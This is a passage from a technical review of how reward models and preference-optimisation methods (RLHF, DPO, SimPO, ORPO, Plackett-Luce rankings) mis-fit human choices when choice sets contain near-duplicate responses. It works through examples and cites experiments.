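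To see whether a real reward model behaves like this, Xu and colleagues trained one on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer with a short no, while GPT-4 tended to add a detail, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. The researchers drew 200 answers from each model, 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing.

GPT-4 also served as the annotator, with instructions that simulated two types of people. For 70 per cent of the choices, the researchers told it that it was trying to learn more about the question, so it usually picked an answer from GPT-4. For the other 30 per cent, they told it that it wanted a concise answer, so it usually picked one from GPT-3.5.

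The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries. Every query had one answer from GPT-3.5, plus one answer from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second. In both sets, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model was a version of PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. The researchers trained the whole network for 150 steps of 16 queries each, or three passes through the data, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

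They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs of answers, one from each model. After training on pairs, the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher about 70 per cent of the time. After training on sets of four, it did so less than 50 per cent of the time.

Annotators choose GPT-4's answer in 70 per cent of test pairs, so a reward model that always prefers GPT-4 will be right 70 per cent of the time, and one that always prefers GPT-3.5 will be right 30 per cent. An accuracy of 70 per cent is about the most that a preference for one source can achieve, and an accuracy below 50 per cent implies that the reward model prefers GPT-3.5 in more than half the pairs. Xu and colleagues confirm this from the scores. The model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher, while the one trained on sets of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

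The two-type model predicts this reversal. If three interchangeable GPT-4 answers share 70 per cent of the choices, each gets 7/30, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 9/30. The fitted odds are 9 to 7 in favour of GPT-3.5, a score difference of about 0.25, and the reward model predicts that 56 per cent of people would choose the GPT-3.5 answer from a pair, when only 30 per cent would. Training on pairs gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of GPT-4 and a score difference of about 0.85, more than three times as large. This may be why the preference for GPT-4 was almost universal after training on pairs, while the preference for GPT-3.5 after training on sets of four was only a tendency.

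Xu and colleagues end with an example that contains a mistake. An annotator chooses a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the number of informative answers then rises from one to three. They write that, under IIA, the probability of choosing the concise answer would increase to 2/3. It would actually fall to 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11, or about 18 per cent, because the odds of choosing the concise answer over each informative one stay at 2 to 3. A probability of 2/3 would be right if there were three concise answers and one informative one. Another version of the passage starts from 3/5 and correctly arrives at 1/3.

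The annotator still chooses the concise answer with probability 2/5, but the logit model predicts 2/11. Fitting the model to the observed choices therefore raises the concise answer's score.

### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment shows that a neural network trained in the ordinary way makes the error the algebra predicts. It is much weaker evidence about how often the error occurs in practice. Xu and colleagues give results for a single prompt, and say that other prompts led to similar results but report no figures for them. The 70 to 30 split comes from their instructions to GPT-4, so they built the two tastes into the data. People might also be less indifferent between three informative answers than GPT-4 was.

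The choice set may also affect AI annotators in ways specific to them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a pre-registered test of the commercial decision model Jev, found that every added option shifted the odds between two existing options by more than random variation could explain.

The most artificial part of the design is that every query contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. With that mix, the reward model reverses any majority below 75 per cent, so a 70 per cent majority was certain to be reversed. If the researchers had instead drawn all four answers at random from a source that produced GPT-4's kind of answer 75 per cent of the time, F would have been about 0.64. The 70 per cent majority would not have been reversed, because some queries would have had two answers of each kind, or three from GPT-3.5. For a reversal with random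 draws, GPT-4's kind of answer would have to make up about 88 per cent of the source. A well-tuned chatbot could be that lopsided, but 88 per cent is well above the 75 per cent that the experiment's mix suggests.

Larger choice sets do occur outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues mention customer service, where a language model suggests several replies and a human agent picks one or writes their own. They propose converting such choices into pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

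### When a model's probability is also its score

Some training methods do without a reward model and use the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a response, ln π(*y*), as the response's score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, introduced one such method, inclusive learning. They objected that RLHF pushes a language model towards a single response that the majority prefers. Their method aims instead to write each kind of response as often as people prefer it. For each recorded pair it minimises

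−ln[π(chosen) / (π(chosen) + π(rejected))],

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with ln π(*y*) as the score.

The smallest test had just two possible responses, which people preferred in a ratio of 2 to 1. The starting model produced the more popular one 77 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning either drove that share towards 100 per cent or, under a heavy KL penalty, left it near 77 per cent. Inclusive learning brought it to two thirds. The larger tests used a toy language with two tokens and responses of equal length, and simulated people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. IIA therefore held in those choices, and none of the tests could show what happens when one answer has more paraphrases than another.

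*RLHF and IIA* supplies the missing case. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase the majority's answer and *M* ways to phrase the minority's. People choose a majority phrasing over a minority phrasing 60 per cent of the time, so the loss pushes the language model to make each majority phrasing 3/2 times as probable as each minority phrasing. Multiplying by the number of phrasings gives the total probability that the tuned model writes the majority's answer:

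(10 × 3) / (10 × 3 + *M* × 2) = 15 / (15 + *M*).

If *M* is also 10, the share is 0.6, as intended. It falls to 0.13 when *M* is 100 and to about 0.015 when *M* is 1,000, even though people's preferences haven't changed. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the share falls to zero as *M* grows, for any choice set size of two or more. The KL penalty in their version of the loss cannot prevent this.

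The tuned model predicts every pairwise choice correctly, but the IIA assumption enters when the same numbers also determine what the model writes. A language model picks from all possible responses with probabilities proportional to exp(ln π(*y*)), which is the logit formula applied to the full set of responses. If people could choose from all 110 phrasings, 60 per cent would still take one of the majority's phrasings. Each majority phrasing would get 6 per cent of the choices and each minority phrasing 0.4 per cent, a ratio of 15 to 1. In a pair the ratio is 3 to 2, and no single set of probabilities can match both ratios.

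Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had already described a related problem with multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model divides its probability among different wordings of the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC". If only "PC" is among the options, it can lose to a wrong answer because "computer" has taken part of its probability. Having many wordings makes each one's score too low in this case, whereas inclusive learning makes their total probability too high because it keeps each wording's probability in line with people's pairwise choices.

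*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning and comparing the totals to fix the multiple-choice case. This would also fix inclusive learning in the example, since a 60 to 40 preference between totals gives the right shares for any *M*. But someone would have to decide which responses count as the same, and then list them or estimate their combined probability.

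### Sequence likelihood calibration

The failure does not depend on the exact logit loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, proposed a method based on sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones until it reaches a fixed margin δ. For each pair, the main part of the loss is

max(0, δ − ln π(chosen) + ln π(rejected)).

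The loss has a second part that keeps the model close to its starting point, usually by training it to reproduce reference text. Xu and colleagues prove that a version that uses a KL penalty for this part fails in the same way as inclusive learning. With choice sets of two, the share of the majority's answer again goes to zero as the other answer gains more phrasings.

A short calculation shows how. If 60 per cent of people prefer one phrasing to another, the average of the main loss is lowest when the difference in log-probability equals δ. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 1 in their experiments, so each majority phrasing would become *e*, or about 2.7, times as probable as each minority phrasing. This favours the majority more than inclusive learning does, and with 10 phrasings of each answer the majority's share would be 73 per cent. But the ratio is still fixed, and a large enough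 number of paraphrases will overcome it. With 100 minority phrasings, the majority's share would be 21 per cent. (The calculation leaves out the second part of the loss, which would pull these figures towards the starting model.)

### Why DPO's reference model cancels the count

DPO also reads scores off the language model, but it divides each probability by the response's probability under the reference model, π₀(*y*). With the same 60 to 40 preference, an exact fit to pairs requires

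[π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)]^β / [π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂)]^β = 3/2,

where *y*₁ is any majority phrasing and *y*₂ any minority phrasing. Tuning must therefore multiply the probabilities of all the majority phrasings by one factor and those of all the minority phrasings by another, and the first factor is (3/2)^(1/β) times the second. Adding up the phrasings of each answer gives

π(majority) / π(minority) = (3/2)^(1/β) × π₀(majority) / π₀(minority).

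The odds do not depend on *M*. If the reference model writes the majority's answer 80 per cent of the time and β is 1, the tuned model will write it with odds of 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1, whether the other answer has ten phrasings or a million. When an answer has more phrasings, each has a smaller probability under the reference model, and dividing by that probability compensates. Holtzman and colleagues corrected multiple-choice scores in much the same way, by adjusting for how likely each string was before the model was given the question.

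Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suggest an interpretation that fits this result, in which DPO makes sense if annotators judge how much better a response is than its probability under the starting model would imply. That is a reasonable description of the two-type example, because people do not mark a response down for having many paraphrases.

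Even with the cancellation, DPO does not reproduce the 60 to 40 split and is not designed to, and a smaller β would push the majority's share much closer to 100 per cent. The cancellation also works only if the scores are already right. If the data come from choice sets of three or more, DPO can learn the wrong order just as RLHF does, and dividing by the reference probability will not correct it.

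### The conjectured link to length

Xu and colleagues suspect that inclusive learning will make language models write too much. They imagine one idea that takes about ten words to express and another that takes about a thousand. The long idea can be phrased in vastly more ways, so a model tuned this way would tend to express it even if 60 per cent of people preferred the short one. They do not test this conjecture.

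Dumoulin and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained three small language models on news sentences: one on sentences of up to 20 tokens, one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and one on a mixture. They then used each model as a simulated annotator that chooses between two sentences in proportion to their probabilities. The annotator trained only on long sentences preferred a short sentence to a long one 97 per cent of the time, although it would hardly ever generate a short one. Every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so long sentences nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones. When the choice was based on average log-probability per token instead, this annotator preferred the short sentence only 5 per cent of the time.

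A method that uses log-probability as a score initially predicts that people will reject long responses. People don't reject responses for being long, so training has to raise the probabilities of long responses until the scores agree with the recorded choices. There are so many possible long responses that even a small probability for each can make most of the model's output long.

The growth in summary length in *SLiC-HF* is at least compatible with this. Summaries averaged 24 words before preference training and 41 after SLiC training directly on human choices, and Zhao and colleagues observed that length kept increasing. They suggested a different cause, namely that other language models had written the responses in the human data. Length did level off in a variant that used the model's own responses, but its summaries still averaged about 38 words. Ordinary RLHF also lengthens summaries,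 and the RLHF system they compared with averaged 33 words, so paraphrase counts can explain at most part of the growth.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) provides a better comparison. Its method scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The paper also tests a version without averaging, whose loss is close to that of inclusive learning. The model trained this way produced long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses, its length-corrected win rate was 11.9 per cent, against 21.5 per cent with averaging. The rank correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for the full method.

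Meng and colleagues also tested CPO, another method that scores responses by their whole log-probability, and found its responses about 50 per cent longer than SimPO's. Both methods learned from the same preferences, so a preference for long answers in the data can't explain the difference by itself. Under the conjecture, an answer with many good paraphrases should lead to long, varied responses. Repetitive text points instead to a more general distortion from scoring whole sequences. The length results support the arithmetic about log-probability better than the explanation based on paraphrases.

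### Whether SimPO and ORPO are exposed

Later methods that do without a reference model mostly average over tokens. SimPO is the best known of them, and *MDPO* (2025) calls it one of the most popular methods of preference optimization. It minimises

−ln σ( (β/|*y*₁|) ln π(*y*₁) − (β/|*y*₂|) ln π(*y*₂) − γ ),

where *y*₁ is the chosen response, *y*₂ the rejected one, |*y*| a response's length in tokens, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) and γ a margin. Xu and colleagues do not analyse this loss. What follows is an inference from its formula, for a model that fits the loss perfectly.

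Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, the margin is zero, and β is 2, which is within the range Meng and colleagues recommend. A 60 to 40 preference then requires a difference in log-probability of (100/2) × ln(3/2), or about 20.3. This makes each majority phrasing about 640 million times as probable as each minority phrasing, compared with 1.5 times under inclusive learning. With a ratio that large, having 100 paraphrases against 10 would no longer matter.

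But the number of possible paraphrases also grows exponentially with length. If the minority's answer allows 23 per cent more choice of wording at each token, it has 1.23¹⁰⁰, or about 980 million, times as many phrasings over 100 tokens, which is enough to cancel the majority's advantage. With a margin of 1, it would need about 44 per cent more choice at each token. SimPO therefore removes the advantage an answer gets from being longer, but not the advantage it gets from allowing more choice of wording. A vague reassurance, for example, might allow more choice than a precise instruction of the same length.

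In practice, SimPO models do not fit the loss perfectly. Meng and colleagues use a small learning rate and report that the tuned model stays reasonably close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, which probably protects it from the worst effects of paraphrase counts. This safeguard is weaker than DPO's ratio because it depends on stopping before the loss has had its full effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that a model without a reference has more freedom to drift.

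Meng and colleagues see the reference model as a source of mismatch between what DPO rewards and what the model goes on to write. In almost half of the training pairs where DPO's score favoured the chosen response, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. They designed SimPO to eliminate this mismatch. In the two-type example, however, some mismatch is desirable. A phrasing of a popular answer should have a high score, but if the answer has thousands of paraphrases, each one should have a low probability. A method that forces scores and probabilities into the same order rules out this mismatch for responses of equal length.

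*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines two losses. One compares the odds P/(1 − P) of the chosen and rejected responses, where P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The other is ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses. Near-duplicates should affect the odds loss in roughly the same way as SimPO, because both average over tokens and neither has a reference model to account for how many phrasings an answer has.

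The supervised part works against this by training the model to write responses as often as they appear among the chosen ones. If every pair contains one response of each type, 60 per cent of the chosen responses are of the majority's type, and the supervised part alone would lead to a 60 to 40 split, however many paraphrases there are. Hong and colleagues give the comparison of odds a weight of only 0.1 to 0.25 in their main models, so the supervised part should have considerable influence. ORPO is therefore probably less exposed than SimPO. But CPO also trains on the chosen responses and still produced much longer text than SimPO, so this is not certain. A direct test would hold people's preferences fixed, vary the number of paraphrases of one answer, and measure how often each tuned model gives that answer.

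## What happens when several completions are ranked at once

An annotator who ranks every response in a choice set gives more information than one who only picks the best. Whether this corrects the errors caused by near-duplicates depends on how developers use the ranking. A logit model can learn the wrong order, the right order with too large a gap, or the exact preference from the same annotators.

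### From InstructGPT to best-of-four

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. As Tang and Feng recount in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), OpenAI trained its reward model on all the pairs each ranking implied rather than on whole rankings, a procedure called rank breaking. A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, use judgements from GPT-4 instead of human annotators. UltraFeedback has four responses for each of about 64,000 prompts, and Nectar has seven per prompt. In many later academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest and the lowest.

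Researchers still used choice sets of four or more responses in 2025 and 2026. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people from five countries chose the best of four responses. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds its sets without annotators. It groups one response that follows all of a user's instructions with several that break some of them, and fits the data as if the fully compliant response had been chosen as the best.

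Evaluation has also moved to sets of four responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model scores each response separately and passes if the correct one scores highest. AI judges can take the same test by reading all four responses together, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), but the score a judge gives one response may then depend on the other three. Malik and colleagues still trained their own reward models on pairs of responses.

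The reported 25 per cent chance of passing by guessing assumes that the wrong responses get unrelated scores. If they were near-duplicates with the same score, a reward model that could not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones would rank the correct response first half the time.

The benchmark also has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. On these prompts, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the right answers. This is a useful check that equivalent answers get similar scores, but it can't detect a violation of IIA because it doesn't measure how often people choose the same answer when it appears in different sets. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves these prompts out because they don't fit a test with one best response.

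### How alike repeated samples are

Near-duplicates matter in practice only if they appear in the same choice set. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the responses using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar content as vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average similarity among one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

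Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired responses had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but note that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the average of about 0.8 on newer models. For a better baseline, they then measured the similarity of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted responses into ideas. In the original study, about 61 per cent of all pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two responses are near-duplicates, but repeated samples do share ideas more often than the baseline explains.

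Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors, and 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48 per cent of the responses that the labelling model could classify. At that rate, about two thirds of random sets of four responses would contain the most common idea at least twice.

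Two responses can share an idea without annotators being indifferent between them. Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare each of many pairs of responses, and often found disagreement. An even split can mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. The responses are near-duplicates only in the first case.

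Zhang and colleagues' figures illustrate how lopsided choice sets can be. They sampled 21 models' responses to everyday prompts in sets of four and had GPT-4o judge which values each response reflected. On average across the models, only 15 per cent of sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. If the four draws are independent, about 4 per cent of responses are traditional, and 94 per cent of the sets with any traditional response have exactly one.

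Xu and colleagues' four-response experiment used the same mix of one response against three, so its design is less artificial than it looks, at least on values. By their formula, a logit model fitted to top choices from such sets would score the traditional response higher unless at least 73 per cent of people preferred the other kind. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between models and prompts and assumes that annotators are indifferent among the three other responses.

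### One population, three ways of fitting it

Suppose again that 60 per cent of annotators like *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally and prefer both to *y*₃, while 40 per cent prefer *y*₃. This time they rank all three. The majority puts *y*₃ last and the minority puts it first, and both groups order *y*₁ and *y*₂ at random. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ have exponentiated scores of 1, and let *w* be the exponentiated score of *y*₃. Annotators prefer *y*₁ to *y*₃ by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison, so *w* should be 2/3.

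With only the top choices, the logit model again fits *w* = 4/3, which is the wrong order.

The full Plackett-Luce likelihood also uses the second choice. An annotator in the majority picks *y*₁ or *y*₂ first, each with model probability 1/(2 + *w*), and then picks the other one ahead of *y*₃ with probability 1/(1 + *w*). An annotator in the minority picks *y*₃ first with probability *w*/(2 + *w*), and then chooses between *y*₁ and *y*₂ with probability 1/2, whatever the value of *w*. Leaving out constants, the average log-likelihood is

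0.4 ln *w* − ln(2 + *w*) − 0.6 ln(1 + *w*).

It is highest where its slope is zero:

0.4/*w* − 1/(2 + *w*) − 0.6/(1 + *w*) = 0.

Multiplying by *w*(1 + *w*)(2 + *w*) and collecting terms gives

1.2*w*² + *w* − 0.8 = 0,

whose positive root is *w* = (−1 + √4.84)/2.4 = 1/2. The order is now right, but the gap is too large. The model predicts that two thirds of people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₃, when 60 per cent do.

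This happens because the model gets both stages of the ranking wrong, but the errors cancel when the stages are added together. In the data, *y*₃ wins the first choice 40 per cent of the time and never wins the second. The fitted model predicts that it wins the first choice 20 per cent of the time and the second choice in a third of the majority's rankings, which is another 20 per cent of all rankings. Both totals are 40 per cent, because a best-fitting logit model must match the total in the data.

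Rank breaking turns each ranking into three pairs. *y*₁ and *y*₂ each beat *y*₃ 60 per cent of the time and split evenly against each other. Bradley-Terry fits these win rates exactly with *w* = 2/3.

| What the developer uses | Fitted *w* | Predicted share preferring *y*₁ to *y*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Top choices | 4/3 | 43% |
| Full Plackett-Luce likelihood | 1/2 | 67% |
| All pairs from each ranking | 2/3 | 60% |

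Rank breaking succeeds here because it relies on what Li and colleagues call context-independent preference, which they point out is a weaker condition than IIA. Under this condition, deleting *y*₂ from an annotator's ranking leaves the order the annotator would have given for *y*₁ and *y*₃ alone. This can hold for every annotator even when the pooled choices violate IIA, but it fails if seeing *y*₂ changes how an annotator ranks the other two.

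The method also needs the complete ranking. If annotators only pick a winner, pairing that winner with each loser does not help. In these pairs *y*₃ beats *y*₁ in 40 per cent of choice sets and loses to it in 30 per cent, so *w* is again 4/3. When a majority annotator picks *y*₁, the records omit that person's preference for *y*₂ over *y*₃, which is the comparison that would correct the error. If the conversion into pairs that Xu and colleagues suggested for customer-service choices works this way, it would therefore fail in this example.

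Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking gives *w* = 2/3 in this population, because those two responses always come from different types. But when IIA does hold, this method makes strong responses look stronger than they are. For example, if rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model with exponentiated scores of 3, 2 and 1, the best-worst pairs fit scores of 5, 2.5 and 1.

### Full rankings can reverse the order the other way

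The full likelihood gave the right order for a 60 per cent majority, but it is biased too. If 46 per cent of annotators like *y*₁ and *y*₂ and 54 per cent like *y*₃, the same calculation gives *w* ≈ 0.93, so the reward model ranks the two near-duplicates above the response that most annotators prefer.

When two completions are near-duplicates, annotators who favor them split their first choices between the two, which lowers both completions' scores. But after ranking one first, the same annotators rank the other above *y*₃, which raises both scores. Whether the net effect raises or lowers their scores depends on how many places the annotator ranks.

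Now suppose that every choice set has *m* near-duplicates and one other response. With top choices, the near-duplicates get the higher score only if more than *m*/(*m* + 1) of annotators prefer them. With full rankings, setting the slope to zero at *w* = 1 gives a threshold of

*m* / ((*m* + 1)*H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*.

| Near-duplicates in the set | Support needed with top choices | With full rankings | With all pairs |
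|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 41% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 32% | 50% |

Switching from top choices to full rankings therefore replaces a bias against common kinds of response with a bias towards them. If one kind has nine near-duplicates, it would rank highest with the support of only a third of annotators. These thresholds apply to annotators who always rank their preferred kind first, and would be less extreme for those with weaker preferences.

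### The efficiency of whole rankings

The full likelihood is usually favored over rank breaking because it wastes less data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods, assuming that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square root of *d*/*n* for *n* rankings. In large samples the full likelihood has the smaller variance, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision.

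For responses with equal scores, we can work out the size of this advantage. The variance of the rank-breaking estimate divided by that of the full-likelihood estimate is

4(*K* + 1)(*K* − *H*) / (3*K*(*K* − 1)),

where *H* is now the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*. The ratio is about 1.04 for three responses, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine. A developer with rankings of four responses would need only about 6 per cent more of them to get the same precision from pairs. The saving may be larger or smaller when scores differ.

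When the Plackett-Luce model is wrong, rank breaking and the full likelihood converge to different values. In the 60 to 40 population, the score of *y*₃ should be ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 below that of *y*₁. Rank breaking converges to this difference, but the full likelihood converges to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, a bias of 0.29. With 100 rankings, this bias is already larger than the rank-breaking estimate's standard error of about 0.20, and more data reduces only the standard error.

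The full likelihood also loses its variance advantage in this population. With *n* rankings, the variance of the estimated gap is about 5.0/*n* with the full likelihood and 4.2/*n* with rank breaking. The efficiency result is therefore no reason to prefer the full likelihood when near-duplicates and divided tastes are common.

Zhu and colleagues also show that scores that are accurate on average are not enough for good tuning. A response that appears in few comparisons can get a high score by luck, and a policy that always picks the highest score will choose it. They construct cases where such a policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however large the dataset is. They recommend discounting responses with little data. This problem arises even when IIA holds.

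### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but the annotator has not made 36 separate judgements, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. One pair can also help predict another without determining it. When three responses have equal scores and A beats C, the chance that B also beats C is 2/3 rather than 1/2.

If *K* responses have equal scores, treating all their pairs as independent makes the reported variance of the estimated scores too small by a factor of (*K* + 1)/3. For nine responses, the true variance is more than three times the reported one, and the 36 pairs carry as much information as about 11 independent pairs. Ignoring the dependence makes developers too confident in the fitted scores, but dependence does not by itself shift them, which is why rank breaking could still converge to 2/3. OpenAI had a related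 problem with InstructGPT. Shuffling the pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, so the researchers kept all the pairs from each ranking in the same batch.

Near-duplicates strengthen the dependence. In the 60 to 40 population, an annotator who prefers *y*₁ to *y*₃ also always prefers *y*₂ to *y*₃. The two pairs repeat a single observation, so adding *y*₂ to the choice set doubles the number of informative pairs without adding information about *y*₃.

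Under the Plackett-Luce model, pairwise comparisons with no response in common are independent even when they come from the same ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proposes using this property to get several comparisons of A with B from one query. An annotator would rank several copies of each response together, and each copy of A would be paired with a different copy of B to give a separate comparison. In theory, this cuts the number of queries roughly in proportion to the size of the choice set. According to the paper, it probably wouldn't work in practice, because a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. In the two-type model, the extra copies add no information, since an annotator who prefers one copy of A to one copy of B prefers every copy of A to every copy of B.

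Rank breaking also discards this dependence. Complete rankings, or even choices of the best of three, can show which responses appeal to the same people, but a dataset of shuffled pairs no longer shows whether the people who like *y*₁ also like *y*₂.

### Training on lists instead of pairs

Tang and Feng ran the most direct comparison of these treatments. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. Ordinary DPO used the best and worst responses. A second version of DPO used the seven pairs per prompt implied by the top two places. Other versions fitted the top choice, or the top two places in order, with either a logit model or a Mallows-type model.

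The table shows win rates in per cent. In both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, seven pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | not reported |
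| Logit, top choice | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Logit, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-type, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-type, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Tang and Feng conclude that ranked choices improve tuning, especially with the Mallows-type model, but the evidence for a general benefit from lists is weak. The raw AlpacaEval results strongly support their conclusion, but the advantage over DPO nearly disappears after correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, it disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. With the same judge and a second base model, Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows-type method scored 51.0 and DPO scored 49.4, with overlapping confidence intervals.

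Rank breaking performed worst in Tang and Feng's experiment, although it was the only exact method of the three in the worked example. These results do not conflict, because Tang and Feng's rankings come from a single reward model that gives every response one score, so no groups with different tastes split the vote. Their experiment tests which loss trains best on a consistent ranking. The seven pairs also include many closely scored responses, which the reward model may order almost arbitrarily, while the best-worst pair avoids them. Training on seven pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary DPO, and the longer training may also have affected the result.

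The Mallows-type model drops the logit assumption. It starts from one central ranking of the responses and makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to φ^*d*. Here *d* is the number of responses in the choice set that the central ranking places higher, and φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2, the three responses in a set have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds of the first against the last are 4 to 1, but would be 2 to 1 without the middle response, so IIA fails.

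IIA fails here for a reason unrelated to similarity. Suppose the central ranking is "cat", "feline", "dog". With φ = 1/2, "dog" has a probability of 1/3 against "cat", and adding "feline" lowers it to 1/7. A logit model, which satisfies IIA, would lower it only to 1/5 if it were fitted to the same pair and gave "feline" the same score as "cat". "Dog" therefore loses more probability to a near-duplicate of "cat" under the model that violates IIA. Tang and Feng require every choice model in their framework to depend on the choice set only through the scores of its responses. As the example of the pony and two bicycles showed, any such model treats a near-duplicate the same as a different response with the same score.

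The Mallows-type loss also gets the 60 to 40 population wrong. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ have equal scores and let *y*₃ be higher by *s*. For full rankings of the three, the loss that Tang and Feng use in training averages

1.6 − 0.2σ(*s*),

up to a positive factor, where σ is the logistic function, as in SimPO's loss. For top choices it averages 1.1 − 0.2σ(*s*). Both fall as *s* rises, so both push the minority's response to the top. The loss gives double weight to the comparison between first and second place in a ranking of three. For the minority, this is a win for *y*₃, but for the majority it is only a coin toss between near-duplicates. The logit model at least got the order right from full rankings.

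Two experiments from 2026 use lists of responses for tasks with more objective standards. Hong, Cheng and colleagues report that when a model learns to follow detailed instructions, several rejected responses give a stronger training signal than one. In their loss, three rejected responses with the same score count as one response scoring ln 3 higher, so the preferred response needs a wider margin when the rejected ones include near-duplicates. But the researchers construct the preferred response to satisfy every instruction, and no group of annotators prefers a rejected response.

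Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train on groups of eight programs. They rank one program above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Two programs stay unordered if each passes a test the other fails, or if both pass the same tests. The loss adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with this partial order. If one program beats another and a third is unordered, the third drops out and the sum reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability for the first two. On two sets of coding problems, this method solved more problems than baselines that reward the number of tests passed or that train on pairs. It avoids forcing an order on programs that test results cannot rank, but a program's results on fixed tests do not depend on which other programs are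 in its group.

### Who has varied the similarity of responses

None of these three training experiments varied how similar the responses in a choice set were, so they cannot show how near-duplicates affect the choice between pairs and lists. Zhang and colleagues did vary similarity, but for a different purpose. Using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, they compared three sources of responses: repeated samples from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that one model wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then picked the response closer to a given value, such as traditional over secular, and the researchers tuned models on the results.

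Tuned models beat their starting points only about half the time with either kind of independent sampling, when the same judge compared them on that value. They won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time with the deliberately varied responses. The instruction also raised the share of everyday choice sets with at least one traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent.

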